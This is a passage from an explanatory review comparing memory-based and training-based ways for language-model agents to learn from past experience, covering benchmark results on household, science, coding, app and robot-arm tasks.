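| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real projects) | 100 | 73 | 77 | 77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 28 | 24 | 32 |
| ReplicationBench (scientific research code) | 90 | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research) | 12 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
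| All | 491 | 257 | 262 | 275 |

Insights helped the agent solve 18 more tasks, a gain of 3.7 points. Workflows added 7 tasks and summaries added 11, though neither is in the table. Insights also helped two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, solve 13 and 9 more tasks. Most of the gains on single benchmarks are small enough to be due to chance, and the 8-point gain on MLGym-Bench comes from one additional task. The main evidence for a benefit is that it appears in all three models.

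Kim and colleagues used a language model to classify how the insights had helped on tasks that the agent solved only with memory. Advice about algorithms accounted for 5.5% of the gains. The rest came mostly from advice on how to work, such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes and testing before submitting. In one case, an insight from a programming contest was to write a short test to check a fix. The agent followed this advice and repaired a bug in the web framework Django that it had failed to repair without memory.

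Advice this general might not need an experience bank, since a fixed list of good habits in the prompt could work as well. Comparing the two would show how much of the gain depends on stored experience. The benchmarks also pose different kinds of problems in a familiar kind of environment, since the agent always writes code and runs commands in a terminal.

### From household chores to science experiments

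Zeng and colleagues, who designed the Hippocam agent with its layered summaries, tested transfer between less similar tasks. They filled agents' memories with household chores from ALFWorld, then had the agents carry out experiments in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. In a second test, they filled the memories with answers to questions that require linking several facts, then had the agents judge whether claims in the FEVER dataset were true. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

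The frozen condition starts every test task with the same memory from the earlier domain. In the stream conditions, the agent stores its science attempts as it goes, starting from either an empty memory or the household memory. ScienceWorld scores are the average progress through each task, and FEVER scores are accuracy, both in per cent.

| Memory system | Science, frozen household memory | Science stream, empty start | Science stream, household start | FEVER, frozen question-answering memory |
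|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | – | – | 59.3 |
| HiAgent (summaries of finished subgoals) | 42.7 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 61.8 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 51.7 | 50.7 | 22.6 | 59.9 |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 42.1 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 55.8 |
| Letta (memory that the model edits) | 40.8 | 59.3 | 54.5 | 59.9 |
| ReasoningBank (lessons) | 53.3 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 55.8 |
| ACE (a playbook of strategies) | 62.7 | 52.5 | 66.5 | 57.9 |
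| Hippocam | 78.9 | 55.9 | 75.1 | 61.8 |

With the frozen household memory, four systems did better on science tasks than the agent without memory and three did worse. Only ACE and Hippocam gained more than 5 points. Hippocam's other mechanisms, such as keeping track of its current goal, could help on any task, but they probably don't explain most of its 30-point gain. Hippocam reached only 55.9% when it started with an empty memory, even though it could store science attempts along the way.

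Starting with the household memory lowered the scores of four of the seven systems in the science stream. A-MEM learned more from the science tasks than any other system when it started with an empty memory, but it scored 8 points lower when it started with the household entries. Mem0's score fell by 28 points, though its comparison covered fewer tasks. These figures come from single runs, and the systems used different amounts of computation, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

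This is one of the few tests in which the memory held nothing from the new domain. The two simulations are still similar, since in both the agent types commands to search rooms and handle objects. The question-answering memories hardly helped on FEVER, where the best system scored 2.5 points higher than the agent without memory. The agent without memory already did well on clearly true or false claims. Most of its errors were on claims with too little evidence either way, and the earlier questions gave little guidance on those.

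How much old experience helps also depends on the target environment. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, memory from each of three other environments raised success on software bugs from SWE-bench and lowered it on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps.

### Why stored experience can make an agent worse

A search that ranks entries by similarity can return instructions for the wrong goal. *STRATA* (2026) gives an example from a group of ScienceWorld tasks about finding living things. An agent without memory solved the task. Hermes, an agent that stores concrete procedures, retrieved one for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it word for word, scoring −100 with one model and −80 with another. *STRATA* adds links between entries with opposing goals, so that a search also returns a warning. Links placed by hand raised the average ScienceWorld score from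 78.7 to 89.8, and links placed by a rule raised it to 96.7.

Stored actions may also no longer fit the environment. The household agents that copied outdated commands lost most of their successes, and Li and colleagues found the same problem with a newer model. GPT-5.4 mini solved 78.4% of the chores without the old transcripts and 59.7% with them. The transcripts made it fail 38 chores it would otherwise have solved and helped it solve 13 others. Whole transcripts can still be useful if their commands work. With newly collected transcripts, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 72.4% to 79.9% on household chores. On ScienceWorld, it improved from 25.5% to 38.3% with transcripts of its own attempts.

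Agents can also misapply good advice. Kim and colleagues examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it. In some, a superficially similar memory led the agent to make wrong assumptions, as when it applied a way of writing files in R to a C++ project. In others, a memory about testing led the agent to rely on its own quick checks and overlook part of the official requirements. Advice about testing was also among the most useful the memories provided, so the same kind of entry can help or harm depending on the task.

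These cases help explain why studies disagree about the best form of memory. In the results that Ferraz and colleagues collected, raw transcripts did best on familiar types of chore, while general insights did better when transferred between coding benchmarks. *STRATA* describes the same trade-off, noting that concrete procedures are both strongly transferable and dangerous because an agent can carry them out directly. An agent that sees both familiar and unfamiliar tasks might do best to store both transcripts and insights, and use transcripts only when a stored task closely matches the new one.

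When tasks have little in common, even the best form of stored experience may not help. *XferAgent* (2026) tests several memory systems on GAIA, a varied set of questions for general-purpose assistants. With one of its two models, the paper's own system scored above the agent without memory, but every competing system scored below it. The gains were modest on household chores, where *XferAgent* scored 88.7%, two competitors scored 88.3% and the agent without memory scored 84.7%. On 60 short programming problems, the best system solved 32 and the agent without memory solved 30.

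A growing memory bank can also make it harder to find the useful entries. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that forget how to do earlier tasks as experience accumulates. The system groups transcripts by the underlying workflow and extracts a reusable skill from each group. Combining transcripts with similar structure improved performance, and the order of tasks also affected how well the agent learned.

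### Elaborate memories and plain retrieval

Many of these systems use a language model to rewrite, link or reorganise what they store. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, compared such designs with ExpRAG, which stores a record of each attempt and retrieves the most similar ones. They also tested their own more elaborate design, ReMem, in which the agent can pause to prune and reorganise its memories while working on a task.

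The table gives success rates averaged over four interactive environments, including ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. ReAct is an agent that writes out its reasoning between actions and has no store of past procedures.

| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32% | 57% |
| Six earlier memory designs | 29–31% | 47–50% |
| Most recent attempts only | 39% | 58% |
| ExpRAG | 46% | 63% |
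| ReMem | 50% | 78% |

None of the six earlier designs, which include Mem0 and A-MEM, beat ReAct. Plain retrieval beat it by 14 points with Gemini and 6 with Claude. ReMem did better still, so elaborate processing can help, but it requires more reasoning during each task. The differences were much smaller on single questions about mathematics, science and tool use, where ExpRAG averaged 59% with Claude, ReMem 58% and the model without memory 54%.

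Plain retrieval depends on the quality of the stored attempts. When the memory also included failed attempts, ExpRAG's success rate on ALFWorld with Gemini fell from 59% to 25%, while ReMem's fell only from 66% to 57%. The agents also had the advantage of learning after each task whether they had succeeded.

In this benchmark, the agent keeps updating its memory as it works through a dataset, so when it reaches an unseen task it has already stored attempts at earlier tasks from the same dataset. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem gained more on datasets whose tasks were more alike, with a correlation between similarity and gain of 0.72 with Gemini and 0.56 with Claude. The results are therefore good evidence that retrieval helps with repeated kinds of task, but they provide little evidence about new kinds.

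Other studies have also found little benefit from extra processing. Kim and colleagues compared ways of choosing insights on three of their coding benchmarks. The average score was 58.4% without memory and 63.0% when the agent retrieved the most similar insights. It was 59.8% when a language model picked the best three from 20 candidates, and 60.8% when the model rewrote the insights to suit the task. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent often can't tell at the start of a long task which knowledge it will need. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on household chores, Hippocam had a 100% success rate with its usual summaries, 100% with one flat summary, and 97.8% with a playbook of strategies. These scores are too close to the maximum to rank the methods.

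In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested the even simpler approach of keeping the whole history in the prompt. Their benchmark has six long tasks, each a sequence of related problems. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

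They score each system with its accumulated experience and again starting afresh on every problem, then express the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If an agent averages 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
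|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent that compresses a long history | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notes that the model writes and updates | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2% |
| ACE | – | 8.6% |

The full history did better than the model's own notes and ACE's playbook. With GPT-5.4, ACE also cost $62.80 to run, against $18.40 for the full history. Mem0 gained as much as the full history, though Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. The margins of error are wide, at 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with the full history. Using the full history works only while it fits in the prompt. The sequences here have at most 90 problems, and a bank with thousands of transcripts would still need a search.

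Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first problem after each change, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions. This is the part of the benchmark closest to a test on unseen tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes carried over the most, though its total gain was lower than with the full history. ACE and GPT-5.4 with the full history carried over almost nothing, so their gains came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Agents often kept using early false assumptions about the database even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

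## The same experience kept in memory or trained into weights

The agents in the previous section kept their weights fixed and learned only through their memories. Their designers could also have trained them on past attempts, using gradient descent to make the successful actions more likely. A fair comparison would give one agent a set of attempts as a memory, train a second agent on the same attempts, do both for a third, and test all three on the same new tasks. Researchers have only approximated this design, and they have reached different conclusions about which method works better.

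### Familiar chores and held-out chores

Training worked better than retrieval on ALFWorld's official unseen split, where the types of chore are familiar. Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on a scripted expert's successful transcripts, and it completed 94.1% of the chores. Without fine-tuning, the same model completed 83.6% with retrieved transcripts in its prompt. The fine-tuning trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

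For a harder test, the researchers trained on three types of chore (moving an object, cleaning it, and examining it under a lamp) and held out three others (heating an object, cooling it, and moving two objects). They also split ScienceWorld's tasks, training on some, such as boiling and measuring melting points, and holding out others, including mixing paint, testing conductivity and growing plants. The table gives success rates on the held-out types. In the last column, the model had retrieved transcripts in its prompt during both fine-tuning and testing.

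| Model | Fine-tuned, no retrieval | Retrieval, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, retrieval added at test time | Fine-tuned with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: Ministral 3 (8B) | 34.4 | 47.5 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| ALFWorld: Gemma 3 (4B) | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 21.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen 2.5 (7B), long-context version | 23.0 | 54.1 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
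| ScienceWorld: Ministral 3 (8B) | 15.6 | 18.8 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| ScienceWorld: Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| ScienceWorld: Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 7.8 | 6.2 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| ScienceWorld: Qwen 2.5 (7B), long-context version | 14.1 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 29.7 |

Fine-tuning alone did badly on held-out types of chore. The ordinary Qwen model completed 86.3% of new chores of the types it had trained on, but only 21.3% of chores of the held-out types. Fine-tuning with retrieval gave the best result in every row except Gemma on ScienceWorld, where nothing helped.

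This table doesn't compare the same experience kept in memory and trained into weights, however. The store held 1,805 transcripts of heating, cooling and moving two objects, and the fine-tuned models had trained on none of them. The table therefore tests a memory refilled with examples of the new task. Ferraz and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on those transcripts to see whether training on them would have worked better.

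The training types allow a closer comparison, because both methods drew on the same transcripts. On these types, fine-tuning beat retrieval on household chores for all four models, with Ministral scoring 98.6% against 54.8%. On the science tasks, fine-tuning did better for the two Qwen models and retrieval did slightly better for the other two.

The figures for fine-tuned models on held-out chores may also be too low. All the ALFWorld models trained for ten passes through the data. In a separate experiment, Ferraz and colleagues trained another model, Llama 3.1, for up to 50 passes. Its success on held-out types often kept rising long after its error on validation transcripts had started to increase, so the usual rule of stopping when validation error rises would have ended training too early.

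### A store without the new chore

Ferraz and colleagues also changed the contents of the store without any further training, which shows how much of the gain came from fresh examples and how much from old experience. The table gives Ministral's success rates on the held-out chores, averaged over three runs.

| Store at test time | Retrieval, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, retrieval added at test time | Fine-tuned with retrieval |
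|---|---|---|---|
| 1,805 transcripts of the held-out types | 44.3 | 68.3 | 91.8 |
| 15 transcripts of the held-out types | 36.1 | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| 1,748 transcripts of the training types | 8.7 | 29.5 | 41.5 |
| Empty | 0.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| The untrained model's failed attempts at the test chores | 0.0 | 31.1 | 60.7 |

Only the row with 1,748 transcripts of the training types tests whether old experience helps with a new type of chore. Those transcripts raised the success rate of the model fine-tuned with retrieval from 30.6% with an empty store to 41.5%. That gain of about 11 points is less than a fifth of the 61-point gain from the full set of fresh examples. The other fine-tuned model got no benefit from the old transcripts. The held-out chores also share many steps with the training chores. For example, moving two objects mostly means moving one object twice.

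The two fine-tuned models did about equally well with an empty store (31.1% and 30.6%). Fine-tuning with retrieval therefore taught the model how to use a transcript rather than more about heating or cooling, and that skill carried over to transcripts of new types of chore. With only fifteen new transcripts, five for each type, the model reached 83.6%.

The failed attempts came from the untrained model, which failed all 61 test chores. When the model fine-tuned with retrieval could read those attempts, it solved 60.7% of the chores. This measures learning from a first try at the same task, not transfer to new tasks. When the model could also read the 1,748 transcripts of the training types, it solved only 41.0%, so a store can become less useful as it grows. On the science tasks, reading failed attempts made the model worse.

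### A robot arm that keeps lessons

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compared memory and training on a simulated robot arm. Tu preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main tests before training any models. The arm has to bring its tip within 5 cm of a cube. Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, looks at the scene and chooses a target position, and the arm moves there. This repeats until the arm succeeds or stops making progress.

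A "teacher" version of the model wrote a lesson after each episode. At the start of a new episode, it retrieved the lessons from the most similar past episodes, along with their first camera images. Its memory held 547 entries. Tu used the teacher's recorded behaviour to train four adapters for the same model. One learned to reproduce only the teacher's actions, and the others also learned to write out the teacher's reasoning, the gist of the retrieved lessons, or both. Tu then tested every version with and without the teacher's memory, on 100 episodes each.

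| What the adapter learned to reproduce | Successes without memory | Successes with memory |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 22 | 48 |
| Actions | 25 | 53 |
| Actions and reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Actions and lessons | 19 | 55 |
| Actions, reasoning and lessons | 26 | 53 |

The main preregistered test compared training on the lessons and reasoning with training on actions alone. Including the lessons and reasoning added one success in 100 episodes, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 13. Tu had set out to detect a gain of 10 points, but with so few episodes, only a gain of about 14 could have been statistically significant. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that training had put the memory into the weights, but did not claim to have disproved it.

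Attaching the memory had a much larger effect. The adapter for actions and reasoning went from 15 successes to 49, a gain of 34 points with identical weights. Tu labels this comparison exploratory because it wasn't one of the preregistered tests. In the preregistered comparison, that adapter with memory scored 23 points higher than the adapter trained on everything, which had no memory. The other adapters gained 27 to 36 points from the memory.

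The model with no adapter did about as well with the memory as the trained versions did, so training added nothing detectable. (Its score of 22 without memory comes from a separate run with different starting positions.)

The two methods did not receive exactly the same information, because the retrieved entries included images while the adapters learned the lessons only as text. Tu did not test the text and images separately. The test episodes came from the same task as the episodes used to fill the memory, so the experiment did not test new kinds of task.

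### Average corrections and specific corrections

Tu's explanation is that training stored an average correction in the weights, whereas the memory supplied a correction for the specific situation. Suppose the untrained model aims 2 cm too far left in half of all starting positions and 14 cm too far left in the other half. The average correction is 8 cm to the right, which leaves an error of 6 cm everywhere and misses the 5 cm target every time. An agent that retrieves an episode with a similar starting position can apply the right correction.

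The arm's first move gives some support to this account. Without memory or training, the model's first target was on average 10.6 cm to one side of the arm's starting point. For the four trained adapters, the average was 7 to 8 cm, close to the teacher's 7.1 cm, and the move varied little between episodes. With memory attached, the average was 3.2 cm and the move varied much more.

Greater variation could be noise, so the correlation between the first move and the correction each episode needed is more convincing evidence. It was between 0.29 and 0.49 for every version with memory, and negative for all four adapters without it.

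Tu goes further and argues that weights can only approximate a situation-dependent correction with a constant. This claim is too strong, because the model sees the camera image and a network can learn to respond differently to different images. A more likely explanation is that the training was too limited. Each adapter had little capacity and trained on 992 useful steps twice and 1,799 unhelpful ones once. Tu acknowledges that more data or a larger adapter might change the result.

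The benefit of memory was much smaller on a harder task with two arms, each with its own target. The left arm succeeded in 14 of 100 episodes without memory and 20 with it. The confidence interval for this 6-point gain ran from −4.5 to +16.4, so there may have been no benefit.

The memory for this task was also weaker, with only about 28 of its 100 entries coming from episodes in which the left arm succeeded. The agent retrieved lessons once, at the start of the episode. The episodes that succeeded only with memory mostly began near the target, at an average distance of 13.9 cm, compared with 21.6 cm for episodes that failed with and without memory. A good first move seems to have been enough only when the target was near.

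### Learning during a sequence of related tasks

The agents in these experiments learned from a fixed collection of past attempts, but a deployed agent gathers experience as it works. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Apple and the University of California, San Diego, November 2026) compares memory and training in this setting. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model worked through 109 tasks in four environments: fixing bugs in one software project, handling files in a simulated set of apps, making measurements in ScienceWorld, and repairing queries to one database.

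The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored them before it learned from them. The score therefore measures how much earlier tasks helped with a new one in the same environment. One version of the agent replayed earlier attempts and their results in its prompt. Another updated an adapter by reinforcement learning, which made the actions in above-average attempts more likely. A third did both. The table gives success rates averaged over five task orders, using the replay rule that worked best, which keeps one successful attempt per task until the space set aside in the prompt is full.

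| Environment | No learning | Reinforcement learning | Replay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in a software project (SWE-bench) | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Apps (AppWorld) | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measurements (ScienceWorld) | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Database queries (BIRD-Critic) | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Replay raised the average by about 21 points and reinforcement learning by 8. Adding reinforcement learning to replay gained another 2 points, which could be chance. The evidence that adding it helps is stronger under a different replay rule, which also keeps failed attempts. Under that rule, reinforcement learning raised the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved the success rate in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. The training method also mattered. When the researchers instead trained the model to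 imitate a copy of itself that could see hints, the average without replay was 27.1%, slightly worse than no learning.

Agents with replay spent fewer steps searching the code, reading documentation and exploring rooms, probably because the answers were already in their prompts. They also skipped checks that the new task required. In the database environment, they increasingly submitted a query without running it first.

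In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 bill between four people. In one attempt, the agent with replay alone asked each of its three roommates for $31.25 and submitted without checking. The agent that also had reinforcement learning asked for the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for replay alone.

Across the environments, adding reinforcement learning made agents check their work more often while keeping the number of lookups low. The researchers caution that they haven't shown the extra checks caused the higher success rates.

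They also retested some of the agents that had learned both ways, using the trained weights and stored attempts together and separately, on tasks the agents had already met. On the software bugs, one such agent solved 43.8% with both, 32.1% with only the trained weights, and 23.6% with only the stored attempts. In the app environment, the stored attempts alone preserved most of the gain, while the trained weights alone did worse than the original model. Because the agents had trained on these tasks, the results show where they had stored what they learned but don't measure how well they would generalise.

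Moving the agents to a different environment is a harder test of old experience. Stored attempts from each of the other three environments helped with software bugs but hurt performance on the app tasks. Agents that carried over both their stored attempts and their trained weights showed the same pattern, while the trained weights alone gave mixed results. The researchers could not identify the cause. One possibility is that the original model often ran out of steps on software bugs, so any example of finishing a task helped, whereas it already solved more than half of the app tasks and had more room to get worse. These tests used only one trained agent per environment for each replay rule, so they don't show how much the results would vary.

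### Training a separate memory for each problem

A system can also use gradient descent to write an external memory. In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026) give each mathematics problem its own memory of 20 trainable vectors, placed in front of the model's input. The model attempts the problem eight times per training step, and ten steps of reinforcement learning adjust the vectors to favour the most common answer. When a similar problem arrives, the system retrieves the vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

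The table gives the percentage of correct answers for this method, for retrieving the text of a past solution, and for training the whole model in advance on all the test problems without their answers.

| Model and test | No memory | Retrieved solution text | Retrieved vectors | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, MATH500 | 45 | 46.3 | 51.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1, AMC23 | 20 | 21.7 | 26 | 27.5 |
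| Llama 3.1, AIME24 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH500 | 67 | – | 72.5 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, AMC23 | 50 | 38.3 | 56 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, AIME24 | 10 | 12.2 | 12 | 20 |

The vectors beat the model without memory on every test. On the largest test, MATH500, they also beat training the whole model, but not on the two smaller ones. Some of their advantage may come from a separate verifier model, which chose between the answers given with and without memory whenever they differed. AIME24 is also so small that a single problem is worth about 3 points.

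Dorovatas and colleagues found that vectors trained on AIME24 helped on AMC23 and vice versa. Both are sets of competition mathematics problems, so this shows transfer to new problems but not to a new kind of task.

Retrieved solution text helped little here, although replaying text was the best single method in the Apple study. This is probably because an attempt at one bug shows how the project's code is organised, and the next bug involves the same code, whereas a solved mathematics problem contains few facts that the next problem needs. The Apple agents also learned whether their attempts had succeeded, while the mathematics system had no correct answers to check its solutions against.

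### Why the results disagree

Training did better than retrieval on familiar household chores but worse on the robot task and in three of the four Apple environments. The amount of training probably explains part of this. Ferraz and colleagues made ten passes through 1,704 successful expert transcripts, and Tu made two passes through 992 useful steps. In the Apple study, the adapter received only eight small updates per task over 21 to 44 tasks, and all its data came from the agent's own attempts. Memory has an advantage when experience is scarce, as it did early in training on Atari games. In the database environment, which had the longest sequence of tasks, reinforcement learning matched replay by the end. None of the three studies varied the amount of experience for both methods, so they don't show whether training overtakes memory as experience grows.

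The variety of the experience also affects what the weights learn. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on records of actions in simulated worlds, then asked it which actions were possible in new situations. With the number of training steps held fixed, increasing the number of distinct examples from 50 to 1,600 raised accuracy from 39.0% to 61.8%. But when the training data covered 20 types of action instead of 5, accuracy at predicting the results of the same five actions fell from 98.7% to 47.7%. The new situations followed the same rules as the training data, so the study doesn't test new kinds of task. It suggests, though, that an agent with a few narrow experiences will have trouble training them into its weights.

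The studies also disagree about whether training helps an agent that already has a memory. Ferraz and colleagues found that fine-tuning with retrieval beat retrieval alone by 20 to 69 points on held-out household chores. Tu found no such benefit, and the Apple researchers found a small one. Ferraz and colleagues trained their models on more than a thousand examples to use retrieved transcripts, while Tu trained the adapters to work without the memory. The Apple researchers trained their agents with past attempts in the prompts, but on far fewer tasks.

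In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning and gave them no memory. Qwen 2.5 trained on easy ALFWorld chores improved from 21.4% to 89.7% on hard ones. Xi and colleagues called a chore hard if the untrained model usually failed it, so the easy and hard sets could include the same types of chore. Their result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the poor results of fine-tuning on held-out types, and is closer to the high scores on ALFWorld's official split.

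When Xi and colleagues moved the trained agents to entirely different environments, the average change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Training experience into the weights can also cause negative transfer. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI's grid-world tasks lowered its score on simulated online shopping from 28.6% to 10.3%.

The kind of knowledge may also matter. Tu cites a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which facts about the current state and step-by-step procedures worked better in the prompt, while general lessons worked better in the weights. Tu suggests that lessons that hold in every situation suit the weights, whereas the robot's lessons depended on the arm's starting position. The Apple results are compatible with this, since replayed attempts supplied facts about one environment and reinforcement learning strengthened the general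 habit of checking. However, the coding agent that Kim and colleagues tested gained mostly from general habits, such as testing before submitting, which it got from retrieved text without any training.
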